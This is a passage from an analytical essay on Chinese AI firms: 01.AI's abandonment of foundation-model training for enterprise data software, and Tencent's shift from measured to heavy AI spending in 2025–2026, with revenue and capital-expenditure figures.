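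The company still trains models in a looser sense, adapting open-weight models to its customers' needs. *Make AI Work* lists "industry and sovereign model training" among the company's services. That phrase could cover anything from light post-training to a new national model, but The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* reported in July 2026 that 01.AI no longer builds foundation models. In September 2026, 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and API access, which had let other companies' software call its models.

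Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reported that Lee has since credited the change to the "DeepSeek moment". But he had dropped Yi-X-Large more than half a year before R1's release, and the teams heard about their move to Alibaba a month before it. DeepSeek's success made that decision look wiser and pushed him to give up 01.AI's smaller models too.

### Lee's case for leaving the race

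Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. Lee thought these improvements were getting too expensive. He told LatePost that going from one chip to ten might give the value of 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. He blamed this partly on a shortage of new data.

The figures were an illustration rather than a measurement. Lee was also inconsistent about how much he doubted scaling. He told LatePost that 01.AI had gone from believing in the scaling law to doubting it in a year. In the 36Kr interview that same week, he said the decision did not come from doubt about scaling laws. The two statements can be reconciled if he meant that larger models would keep improving but 01.AI couldn't recover the cost. According to Sun (2024), he had said something close to this in December 2024, that scaling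 laws still held but had become less efficient.

Lee also thought that a lead wouldn't last long enough to pay for itself. He told LatePost that a company with an outstanding model could put off questions about revenue, but that no Chinese company had such an advantage yet. Yi-Lightning soon became an example. Within five months of releasing it, 01.AI preferred a competitor's free model.

Large companies can absorb such a loss. According to reports at the time, ByteDance would invest $7 billion in large models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model startups had raised between them. Large companies can also spread the cost over more users. In March 2025 Lee said that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could justify a pretrained model. If training costs $250 million a year, the cost per user is $1 with 250 million users and $250 with one million.

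Lee concluded that a startup should spend money on chips only if it could say what revenue would follow, as with computers or travel. He told LatePost that a company shouldn't fight a battle it couldn't win, and shouldn't pay for users who would leave once the advertising stopped. A company whose losses were five, ten or twenty times its revenue would eventually have no answer for its investors.

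### The training budget and the revenue

Lee estimated that training huge models on 5,000 or 10,000 chips would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. That is about 15 to 22 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue, which was a little over 100 million yuan, or $13.6 million at the exchange rate Wu and Lu use. It is also six to nine times the company's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan.

Lee's estimate looks a little high. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800, 5,000 chips would cost about $88 million a year and 10,000 would cost $175 million. Those amounts are still 6 to 13 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue, not counting salaries and data.

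The bigger weakness is that a company doesn't have to train on so many chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million, about 40% of 01.AI's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year, to leave time for experiments, would have cost about $36 million at the same rate. 01.AI could not have paid that out of revenue, but a startup with a $250 million funding round could have managed it for several years. DeepSeek's engineers were exceptionally good at saving computation, and 01.AI might have needed many more chips to get the same result. Still, V3 undermines Lee's claim that a startup could not possibly train a model near the frontier.

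DeepSeek also reduced the reward for pretraining, as Zhu Xiaohu's argument about cheap copying implies. If 01.AI had spent $36 million a year on pretraining and matched DeepSeek's model exactly, its customers could still have used DeepSeek's for free, so 01.AI would have had the same sales and $36 million less. After R1, the lack of extra sales was a better reason than cost to give up pretraining.

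This reasoning depends on other developers continuing to release good open-weight models. 01.AI protects itself by working with several, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. It could switch models if one developer stopped publishing weights, but if they all stopped, it would have to pay for access, keep using old models or start training its own again without most of the people who used to do it.

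Startups also rarely pay for research out of revenue. Investors fund it in the hope of much more revenue later, so a startup can survive a ratio of 15 or 22 as long as they stay hopeful. Lee expected investors to lose hope. He said that a Chinese company spending $500 million a year would face hard questions even if it had raised more than a billion, and he called 2025 a year of "commercial elimination". His argument depends more on what investors would do than on the cost of chips, and the startups that kept training have tested that prediction.

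### The "Palantir of China"

01.AI began its new business on March 17, 2025, by launching WanZhi, a platform for installing and customizing DeepSeek's models inside companies, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption*. Its first customers were to come from finance, gaming and law.

Lee now calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China", after the American company whose software combines the scattered data of governments and large businesses to help them make decisions. One well-known customer is Airbus, which was building its A350 airliner in four countries. Palantir put the data on production plans, parts deliveries and defects into one system, and Airbus delivered the planes 33% faster, according to *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (二毛, 2026).

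This kind of software is built around what Palantir calls an ontology. It records a company's customers, orders, stock and staff, how they relate to one another, and who may do what with them. If a supplier is late, an AI system can use the ontology to find the orders that need the missing part, the customers who placed them and the manager who can approve a substitute. Lee compares a language model without this information to a brilliant new graduate who doesn't know how the company works. He told the news site Huxiu in June 2026 that many companies had installed DeepSeek and then found that nobody used it (宋思杭, *对话李开复*, 2026).

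01.AI's main product for executives, Boss AI, lets them ask questions about their company's data and chart it. It runs on the customer's own machines because many companies don't want sensitive data to leave the company. Lee himself uses an assistant that reads meeting records and warns him which important employees might resign.

Lee is also the company's chief salesman. He told 宋思杭 that he had met more than a hundred chief executives one-to-one in a year, half of them outside China, and that 10% to 15% of these meetings led to a contract. He prefers to deal with chief executives because a company's IT department can buy an agent but can't reorganize the business. 01.AI has projects with the local governments of Wuhan and Neijiang and a joint venture with the agricultural conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on chicken farms. It is also working on AI systems for Kazakhstan. About half its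 business comes from outside China, but Lee has ruled out the United States because buyers there are wary of Chinese software.

This suits 01.AI's limited means better than training models did. With about 240 employees, the company can't outspend Alibaba, but Lee can get a meeting with almost anyone. 二毛 sees this reliance on Lee as a weakness. If customers are really buying his advice and reputation, the company will struggle to grow beyond the number of people he can meet. 01.AI says that using its own decision software increased its orders fivefold and doubled the share of sales leads that became contracts. But Lee was also selling in person during that period, so it's unclear from these figures how much the software contributed.

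His view of customized work has also changed. In January 2025 he told 36Kr that 01.AI was concentrating on standard products to avoid one-off projects, which often lose money. By June 2026 he thought customization might be a way to grow, because AI had cut the time between a demonstration and a usable product to somewhere from a day to two months. He may be right about the programming, but understanding a customer's business and getting the customer to accept and pay for the result take longer, and AI has probably done less to speed them up.

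### Orders, revenue and profit

01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million. Its orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, according to *李开复内部讲话* (宋思杭, 2026), which includes the text of Lee's speech to staff for the company's third anniversary. In the speech, Lee set a target of 1.5 to 2 billion yuan in contracts for the year. If the order total and the target count the same kind of contract, the company had already reached the bottom of its target range by May, so the May total may include orders from earlier years.

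01.AI's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan was about two and a half times its 2024 revenue, good growth for a company that had just given up its original business. But Lee had forecast 100 million for the first quarter alone. Either that quarter fell short or the other three averaged at most 50 million.

*曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (黄晓彬, 2026) estimates that orders of 1.5 billion yuan would produce 700 to 800 million in revenue, much of it spread over several years, assuming that half of the orders again turn into revenue. The other half isn't necessarily lost, because a company can book revenue from a long project only as it completes the work. Nearly half of the 1.5 billion consists of annual subscriptions, which are more predictable than single projects. But a few large customers account for most of the orders, so losing one would hurt the company.

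黄晓彬 also cites an industry estimate of 200 to 300 million yuan a year for the wages of a team like 01.AI's. Wages alone may have used up its 2025 revenue. If revenue does reach 700 million yuan a year, the company could make a profit, provided customized projects don't need many more people. Some reports say Lee promised to break even in a quarter of 2026, but in the text of his speech he promised it for a quarter of 2027.

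SenseTime, which made its name in image recognition in the 2010s, shows the risk of selling advanced technology to companies and public bodies that want a lot of custom work and pay slowly. It lost 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of 3.8 billion in 2024, according to 二毛, and a year later customers still owed it more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old. 01.AI is much smaller and spends less on research, but its local-government projects expose it to the same kind of customer.

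01.AI plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. According to The Standard, Lee told Bloomberg that the listing would come after the fiscal year ends in December and that the company was raising money beforehand and dismantling its offshore holding structure. In October 2026, state-backed investors in Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, and 01.AI agreed to put its headquarters in Linping, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

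The investment gives 01.AI more time, but it is weak evidence that the business will be profitable, because a district government gains a well-known company and help for its factories even if the shares do badly. 张留 (2026) reported in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* that the agreement also commits 01.AI to building AI tools for local exporters. Lee told 张留 that the total valuation of Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably exceed that of its foundation-model companies within three years, or by November 2029.

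### The forecast of three survivors

In March 2025, when 01.AI had just turned to DeepSeek, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reported that Lee expected only three Chinese models to survive, those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. According to TechNode, he thought investors were losing interest in expensive foundation models and turning to applications and infrastructure.

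The three companies Lee expected to survive are all still among China's leading developers, but they are not the only ones left. 01.AI was one of six startups that the Chinese press called the "six little tigers" of large models, and four of the six kept training general models.

| Startup | General models | Latest known value or funding |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | still training | just over $30 billion (July 2026) |
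| Zhipu | still training | HK$360 billion, about $46 billion (September 2026) |
| MiniMax | still training | HK$100 billion, about $13 billion (September 2026) |
| StepFun | still training | raising almost $2.5 billion (May 2026) |
| Baichuan | stopped in 2025 to work on medicine | 20 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion (2024) |
| 01.AI | stopped in 2025 to serve companies | more than $1 billion (2023) |

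Moonshot is the clearest counterexample. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis on December 3, 2026. It also puts the model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore ranked above every open model from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies on Lee's list, which had left out Moonshot.

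Investors were also far more patient than Lee expected. Moonshot raised more than $700 million in one round in early 2026 and was soon discussing raising up to $1 billion more at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to China Daily (2026). *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reported that by July the company was close to finishing a round that valued it at just over $30 billion. The almost $2.5 billion that StepFun planned to raise, according to *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026), would pay for at least eight years of training at the annual cost Lee had called unaffordable, although StepFun probably spends more than that each year by now.

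The share prices are less reliable evidence than the funding, because shareholders don't yet know what a model company is worth. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and in March each was worth roughly $40 billion. By September Zhipu had risen a little, but MiniMax had lost about two thirds of its March value.

The four have also not shown that their revenue can cover their costs. In September 2026, 字母榜 still knew of no foundation-model company except Anthropic that was publicly reported to be profitable. Lee had predicted that investors would stop covering the losses of companies like Zhipu and MiniMax, but they covered them for longer and on a larger scale. He gave no date for his forecast, so it could still come true if investors lose patience in 2027 or 2028.

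Bloomberg described the forecast in two ways, as only three models surviving and as three companies eventually "dominating" the Chinese market. Twenty months later, the first version is wrong so far, since the four startups, Baidu and Tencent are all still training models. The second could still be right, because many small developers can survive in a market where three large ones have most of the users.

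### Whether 01.AI could have kept up

All four of the startups that kept training are still in business, and the most valuable is worth more than 40 times what 01.AI was worth in 2023. Lee did not necessarily give up a fortune by stopping, because the startups with stronger models, more money or more committed researchers had better reasons to continue and would have been more likely to succeed anyway.

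01.AI's position was already getting worse when it left the race. Huang Wenhao, who led its pretraining team, went to ByteDance in August 2024, and Li Xiangang, another core member, left at about the same time. According to 黄晓彬, at least six co-founders and senior managers have now left, including Gu Xuemei, whom Lee had put in charge of model training in January 2025. 宋思杭 notes that 01.AI also raised money less often than its rivals. To stay in the race, it would have had to replace its best people while persuading new investors that it could beat Alibaba, one of its shareholders.

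01.AI's departure from pretraining may have helped its rivals. If 01.AI and Baichuan had also been raising billions for pretraining in 2025 and 2026, all six companies would have competed for the same investors, chips and engineers, and one of the other four might have failed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in early 2025 01.AI needed another $500 million to train competitive models for two years, and that investors expected a successful model startup to be worth $3 billion. They would have needed at least a one-in-six chance of success to break even on average. At Moonshot's later valuation of $30 billion, a one-in-sixty chance would have been enough. Lee's caution looks much worse at the higher figure, but nobody could have counted on a valuation that high when he made the decision.

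A venture fund can invest in thirty startups that each have a one-in-thirty chance of success, and do well if one of them becomes another Moonshot. A founder facing the same odds has only one company, and it will probably fail. Lee has spent much of his career as a venture capitalist, but at 01.AI he reasoned like a founder who wanted his company to survive.

Lee may also have judged 01.AI by too high a standard. When he explained the decision to 宋思杭 in 2026, he said he had asked how much money the company would need to become number one and how likely it was to succeed. StepFun has never led the field, yet investors were ready to give it almost $2.5 billion. A startup could stay in the race by being good enough to attract the next round of funding. In 2025, 01.AI was more likely to do that than to come first, though even that was uncertain after it had lost the head of its pretraining team.

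## Tencent's argument that being first does not matter

Kai-Fu Lee gave up training large models because he thought 01.AI couldn't afford to continue. Tencent had the money to start much faster, but its chief executive, Pony Ma, argued in 2023 that it would gain little by hurrying. The company kept to a measured pace through 2025, although by the end of that year a chip shortage was also slowing its spending.

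### The light bulb

At Tencent's shareholder meeting in May 2023, two months after Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, Ma was asked about AI and ChatGPT and compared AI to electricity. He said that in the long run "introducing the light bulb a month earlier wasn't that important", Deng and Jiang report in *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*. He cared more about building a solid base of algorithms, computing power, data and, above all, uses for the technology. He thought many companies were rushing to lift their share prices.

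Ma said that Tencent had first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity but had come to think that such a chance comes only every few hundred years, according to TMTPost's *Pony Ma*. Tencent was already developing its Hunyuan model, and its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that week that the company was collecting training data from across the internet. Ma's claim was about timing, and he didn't say that AGI was distant or that models were worth less than applications.

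Ma's point is easy to defend for a delay of one month, since few people in the industry would say that a month decides anything, but Hunyuan came out almost six months after Ernie Bot. Still, the history of the light bulb supports Ma over a longer delay. Joseph Swan demonstrated a working lamp in England in early 1879, most of a year before Thomas Edison's public demonstration in the United States, and the two men merged their British businesses in 1883.

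But the comparison confuses the interests of customers with those of shareholders. It mattered little to people who bought lamps which inventor came first, but Tencent's shareholders need to know whether a company that arrives late can still win customers.

### Four premises

Ma never set out the argument in full. For a company to lose little by waiting, roughly four things have to be true:

1. AI spreads slowly enough that many customers are still undecided when the company arrives.
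2. The company's existing users and products survive the wait.
3. Waiting saves it from expensive mistakes.
4. Several models, including other developers', can serve its products, so it doesn't depend on its own.

Electricity fits the first premise well. Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Businesses have also been slow to profit from AI, as Robin Li complained in 2026. Consumer chatbots spread much faster because people only have to download an app, while factories had to be rebuilt to use electric motors. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for Tencent's cloud business than for its chatbot.

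The second premise held up best. WeChat and its mainland version had 2% more monthly users at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19% that year, while Baidu's was shrinking. A chatbot can replace many web searches, but not a message from a friend or a match against other players. Lau told analysts in August 2025 that even AI search did little harm inside WeChat, because most views of its articles come from sources other than search, such as subscriptions. Tencent could be late without much harm partly because early chatbots didn't compete with its main products, as they did with Baidu's.

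There is less support for the third premise. Tencent avoided some waste because, unlike 01.AI, it never had to build a business on selling access to a model that a free competitor would soon match. But in November 2025, more than two years after Hunyuan's launch, Tencent was still hiring leading researchers and rebuilding the systems it used to prepare data, pretrain the model and run reinforcement learning. Lau described these changes as improvements to a strong engineering team. They also suggest that a company can't learn how to train a good model just by watching others.

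### Tencent's earlier late arrivals

Tencent's record gave Ma reason to be confident about catching up. Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts wrote in March 2025 that Tencent had often entered markets late and then, with WeChat's help, narrowed the gap or overtaken the first company.

Tencent released WeChat in January 2011, about a month after the phone maker Xiaomi released a similar app called Miliao. The delay was similar to the one in Ma's light bulb example. Few people had settled on a mobile messaging app by then, and Tencent could bring in users from QQ, its older messaging service.

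Tencent did worse with microblogs, short public posts like those on Twitter. It launched Tencent Weibo in 2010, less than a year after Sina Weibo appeared. By then many celebrities had built large followings on Sina's service, and their readers had little reason to leave. Tencent closed its service in 2020.

Tencent's late entry into short video was a partial success. It added Video Accounts to WeChat in 2020, more than three years after ByteDance launched Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. By early 2026, Video Accounts ranked second among China's short-video platforms by daily users, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). It had become a large business, but WeChat's enormous audience was not enough for it to overtake Douyin. Entering early had not given Tencent the lead either. It had released another short-video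 app, Weishi, in 2013, three years before Douyin.

These cases suggest that Tencent can arrive late if it reaches people through WeChat or QQ before they have something to lose by leaving a rival. A late chatbot has a better chance than a late social network because its users don't have to persuade their friends to switch. For the same reason, WeChat's social network gives Tencent less of an advantage in chatbots, since WeChat users can open ByteDance's Doubao whenever they like. Users may also become harder to win over as rival chatbots store more of their past conversations and documents. When an analyst raised the danger of being late in March 2026, management replied that AI was many races rather than one.

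### DeepSeek in Yuanbao

In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, Tencent added the model to its chatbot, Yuanbao, alongside Hunyuan, and let users choose between them. It also used DeepSeek's models in WeChat search and in the game Peacekeeper Elite, where a virtual assistant teaches players to shoot. Tencent employees said that Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made the decision themselves and that the two companies had no financial relationship, according to AI Proem's *Tencent’s AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches*.

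Tencent's Yuanbao briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China, ahead of DeepSeek's own app, which had offered the same R1 model first. This is good evidence for Ma's view that being first matters little, at least when the first company gives its model away.

It is harder to say how much DeepSeek increased Yuanbao's lasting use, because Tencent was also promoting the app heavily that quarter. On Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, Lau said this spending had increased the number of users "quite a bit", and that Tencent had then focused on improving the product to keep them. Downloads show that people were curious, but many may have stopped using the app after a few days. By autumn Tencent was relying more on WeChat to bring people in. For example, users could ask Yuanbao for a summary in the comments under a video or article.

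Ma compared the use of two models to Tencent's games business, which publishes both its own games and games licensed from others. The comparison explains why he was comfortable with a competitor's model, but a publisher that licenses a foreign game for China usually gets exclusive rights. DeepSeek's weights were open to everyone, and Baidu added R1 to its search engine in the same month, so Tencent closed a gap in quality without gaining a lead.

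The fourth premise therefore held in early 2025, when borrowing a model let Tencent catch up within weeks. It depends on other developers continuing to publish models good enough for Tencent's products. Tencent kept improving Hunyuan, so it evidently didn't want to rely completely on those developers. Dowson Tong's remark in January 2026 that different models serve different purposes fits this approach.

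### Spending in 2025

Tencent spent heavily on hardware even though it was patient about launching products. Its capital expenditure more than tripled in 2024, to 76.8 billion yuan, and almost half of that came in the last quarter. Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI* attributes the jump at the end of the year largely to purchases of GPUs for inference. Most of the buying therefore came before R1 appeared. Tencent had also been stockpiling advanced chips in response to American export controls, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025).

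In March 2025, Lau said that capital expenditure would rise to a "low teens" percentage of that year's revenue. The ratio had been 12% in 2024, according to RTÉ, so this was a small increase, but spending itself was expected to rise more because revenue was growing. Morningstar took the guidance to mean about 90 billion yuan, while Jiemian thought the total could pass 100 billion.

Spending fell short of both figures, as the table shows.

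| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 36.6 | +386% |
| Q1 2025 | 27.5 | +91% |
| Q2 2025 | 19.1 | +119% |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | −24% |
| Q4 2025 | 19.6 | −46% |

The total for 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, only 3% more than in 2024 and about 10.5% of revenue. At 13% of revenue, it would have been 97.7 billion. The large percentage fall in the fourth quarter was partly due to huge purchases a year earlier.

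Capital expenditure is also an incomplete measure of Tencent's effort, because it leaves out costs such as researchers' pay and advertising. Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on its Hunyuan model and Yuanbao chatbot in 2025, including more than 7 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says*. The total excludes spending on AI for its existing products and on the chips it rents to cloud customers. So Tencent was spending more on its model and chatbot while its equipment purchases were well below the previous year's.

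Unlike 01.AI, Tencent could pay for this from its other businesses. *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Ma said in May 2025 that existing revenue would help cover the cost of new AI products until they earned substantial returns in the long term.

### Chip supply or choice

Tencent's explanation for its spending changed during 2025. In May, soon after the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, Lau said on the *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. The company would use its stockpile first for advertising and content recommendation, which brought immediate returns, and then for training.

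Lau gave two reasons why Tencent could manage. It was moving away from the American belief that better models need ever larger clusters of chips, because it had trained good models on a smaller cluster and saw more to gain from post-training. It could also get more out of the chips it had. Software that doubles the number of answers a chip can produce adds as much capacity as doubling the number of chips. Tencent could also use smaller models for simple tasks and run some of those models on other kinds of chips. Lau preferred these measures to "just force buying GPUs".

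These are sensible ways to save money, but believing in them was also convenient for Tencent when it couldn't freely buy the best chips. Lau himself expected reasoning models and agents to need many more tokens, which would offset some of the savings.

In August an analyst asked why Tencent didn't put much more capital into its AI products. Lau replied that it was increasing its spending but had to do so "in the right tempo" rather than put everything into chips, staff and marketing. Tencent was still looking for the best use of ima, an assistant that works with a user's own documents, so he saw no point in advertising it heavily yet. This applies Ma's 2023 argument to a particular product. Lau also said that Tencent had not revised its spending target, though he didn't know which American chips it would be able to import.

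Part of the uncertainty came from Beijing. That month, *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* (Liu, 2025) reported that China's internet regulator had just told Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips.

By November Tencent expected to miss the target. When an analyst asked whether the reason was chip supply, a new strategy or lower expectations of demand, Lau said it was chip supply (Tencent, 2025). He repeated this in March 2026, telling reporters that trouble getting advanced chips had kept the year's spending below the company's expectations (Mo and Kim, 2026, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026 after chip curbs*).

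On the same November call, however, Lau said that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use. The two statements are compatible because Tencent served its own products first and rented out what was left, so a shortage would mainly hurt cloud customers. Lau said that cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips. If he was right that Tencent had enough for itself, the shortage did little to slow Hunyuan or Yuanbao in 2025. But a company with more ambitious plans for its models might have found the same stockpile too small.

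Lau didn't think more ambitious plans were urgent. When another analyst asked whether Tencent risked losing the market to more aggressive companies, he said that no Chinese model was decisively better than the rest and that Tencent was not "really behind".

Chip supply can explain why Tencent missed its target, but not why it set a modest one. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than $50 billion over three years, or about $17 billion a year. Tencent's guidance, as Morningstar read it, implied about $12.5 billion for 2025. The comparison is rough because Alibaba has a larger cloud business to equip, but Tencent had the money to plan for more. In March 2025, before the H20 restrictions, it announced that it would buy back at least HK$80 billion of its own shares that year. It did so, spending roughly 73 billion yuan, nearly as much as its entire capital expenditure.

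## Tencent's change to heavy spending in 2026

In 2025, Tencent's capital expenditure was about 10% of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 39%. By then the company was borrowing heavily and telling staff that AI was a matter of survival. In between, Tencent hired a new chief AI scientist, rebuilt its Hunyuan model and released WorkBuddy, an agent for office work that quickly became popular.

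### A new chief scientist and an admission

Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in December 2025, according to two accounts of a talk he gave the following June: Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* and Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, a machine-translated transcript. At OpenAI, Yao had worked on the agents Operator and Deep Research. Before that, he had proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning about a problem and taking actions, such as looking something up.

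Tencent put Yao in charge of its language model and of the systems that train and run it. It also created three departments for AI infrastructure and data, which took over resources from the WeChat, games and cloud businesses, according to TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*.

On January 26, 2026, Pony Ma told a staff meeting that Tencent had moved too slowly in AI and that its AI infrastructure was weak. Just over two months earlier, Martin Lau had told analysts that the company was not "really behind". Ma also said that AI was the only part of the business worth spending heavily on at the time.

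Tencent was behind in chatbots. In one week of December 2025, ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million users, DeepSeek had 82 million and Tencent's Yuanbao had 21 million. Tencent responded by giving away 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao over the Spring Festival.

TMTPost argued that Tencent's habit of arriving late would not work this time, because the leader in AI attracts more users and data, which improve its model and attract still more users. This may be true of chatbots, but DeepSeek had few users when it built V3, so a company does not need a large audience to build a strong model.

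### Hy3 and the "long-term game"

Tencent started rebuilding its training systems in February. It released a preview of the new model, Hy3, at the end of April and the finished version in July, according to 卫夕指北's *小微日活3000万* (2026).

Yao said there was no secret to Hy3. His team had rebuilt the infrastructure for pretraining and reinforcement learning, improved the data, and changed how it tested the model. Public tests tend to use a single long, precise question, but real users often type something vague and then ask follow-up questions. Tencent released the preview partly to find faults that don't show up in public tests.

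Before Tencent's own pretraining was ready, Yao also sent some of his best post-training engineers to improve Yuanbao. Many engineers didn't understand why. He thought keeping Yuanbao's users would matter for later models, because developers can learn from their questions what a model gets wrong. An application can therefore help a company build a better model, as Robin Li had argued in Paris in 2024.

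At a Tencent conference on June 5, Dowson Tong asked Yao whether the company was slow. Yao replied that AI was a "long-term game" that had barely started, and compared the moment to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new. He expected the field to diversify beyond chatbots into many kinds of products. He also said some detours were normal for a company doing something for the first time.

A long AI race could give a company time to recover from a late start, but that doesn't justify spending slowly. A company that expects the race to last twenty years might still want to invest heavily in the third year, especially if it has fallen behind.

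Yao isn't an application-first skeptic. He said the most important task was "establishing a long-term, AGI-based organization in China", with solid foundations, useful products and research into new methods. Zheng and Liao reported this as something China needs, but in the transcript he is explaining why he joined Tencent, and he adds that he hopes to bring more exploratory research into "our organization". He probably meant that Tencent should become such an organization. He gave no date for AGI.

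### Hy4 and the message to staff

Tencent released a preview of its next model, Hy4, on August 28 and the finished version on November 4. In its third-quarter filing, Tencent reported that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, as of November 6. A single leaderboard is limited evidence, and Yao had complained in June that Chinese developers like to game rankings. The company also released Hy4 flash, which costs 95% less to use than Hy4.

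On November 11, Tencent's 28th anniversary, Ma and Lau spoke to all staff online. They said half the people in the core businesses should defend those businesses, like an army, while the other half should go to sea, like a navy, to fight for new AI business. A rumor soon spread that Tencent would lay off half its staff. The company denied it, and its workforce had grown by more than 3,000 in the third quarter, to 119,398.

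On November 16, Tencent published notes from the talk, and 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese news service, reported them that evening. According to the notes, companies that failed to invest in the "intelligence revolution" would be overturned by it. *腾讯的危机感从何而来* (2026), a commentary in Zhejiang Daily, suggests that Tencent published the notes partly to answer the rumor. Management therefore probably chose the wording with outsiders in mind, though staff had already heard similar language.

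The notes also explain why Tencent was spending so much. AI was at an early stage, so the company had to build all its own infrastructure, and prices were soaring because everyone else was investing too. But if Tencent waited, it might not get a chance to take part.

In 2023, Ma had compared AI to the light bulb to argue against hurrying, but management now used electricity to argue for investment. It said AI was at the stage when people used electric power only for lighting, before they had appliances or electric factories. Management believed most of the valuable applications were still to come, and it wanted Tencent to be ready for them.

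Management also promised to be pragmatic, stay within its means and compare its spending with the value it created, according to the fuller text of the message in *腾讯内部讲话曝光* (The Paper, 2026). But Ma told staff that this was Tencent's first business to need so many physical assets, and that even now it was "a bit late" (*腾讯谋变！*, Securities Times, 2026).

### The third quarter of 2026

A week after the talk, Tencent reported third-quarter capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan, up 527% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to 凤凰网财经's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026).

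The table gives amounts in billions of yuan. The last column shows how much Tencent's new AI products changed its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock awards and some other items. These products are mainly the Hy models, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the coding assistant CodeBuddy, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat.

| Quarter | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | Loss on new AI products |
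|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 192.9 | 13.0 | 7% | not available |
| Q4 2025 | 194.4 | 19.6 | 10% | not available |
| Q1 2026 | 196.5 | 31.9 | 16% | 8.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 204.8 | 52.8 | 26% | 10.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 207.3 | 81.4 | 39% | 15.2 |

The rise from 7% to 39% somewhat exaggerates the change, because the third quarter of 2025 was the low point of a year in which Tencent couldn't get all the chips it wanted. The increase is still very large when the first nine months of each year are compared, with the share rising from 11% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Spending in the latest quarter was also 2.2 times the pre-2026 quarterly record of 36.6 billion yuan, set in late 2024.

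Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan. Without the new AI products, it would have risen 8% to 83.3 billion, so those products cost Tencent about 15.2 billion yuan in one quarter. They lost 34.5 billion yuan in the first nine months. In all of 2025, Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao.

Most of the 15.2 billion yuan was spent on developing the products rather than running them. 卫夕指北 calculates that the new products reduced Tencent's gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing a service, by only about 2 billion yuan. Research and development spending rose 42% to 32.4 billion yuan, while marketing spending rose 6%. If the products attract many more paying customers, Tencent can spread the research cost over more revenue.

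Very little of the new equipment's cost has been deducted from profit so far, however, because a company records the cost of a server gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use it. If Tencent depreciated all 81.4 billion yuan evenly over five years, the charge would be about 4 billion yuan a quarter. Its depreciation of property and equipment has already risen from 7.3 billion yuan to 12.0 billion in a year, and it will keep rising as new servers go into use.

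### Prepayments and borrowing

Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for long-lived assets, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. A year earlier it had been plus 58.5 billion. 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) gives the calculation:

2.6 (cash from operations) − 65.1 (capital expenditure) − 4.6 (media content) − 2.0 (leases) = −69.1

The 65.1 billion is what Tencent paid for capital expenditure in the quarter. The higher figure in the table, 81.4 billion, is the value of the assets Tencent recorded in the quarter, whenever it paid for them.

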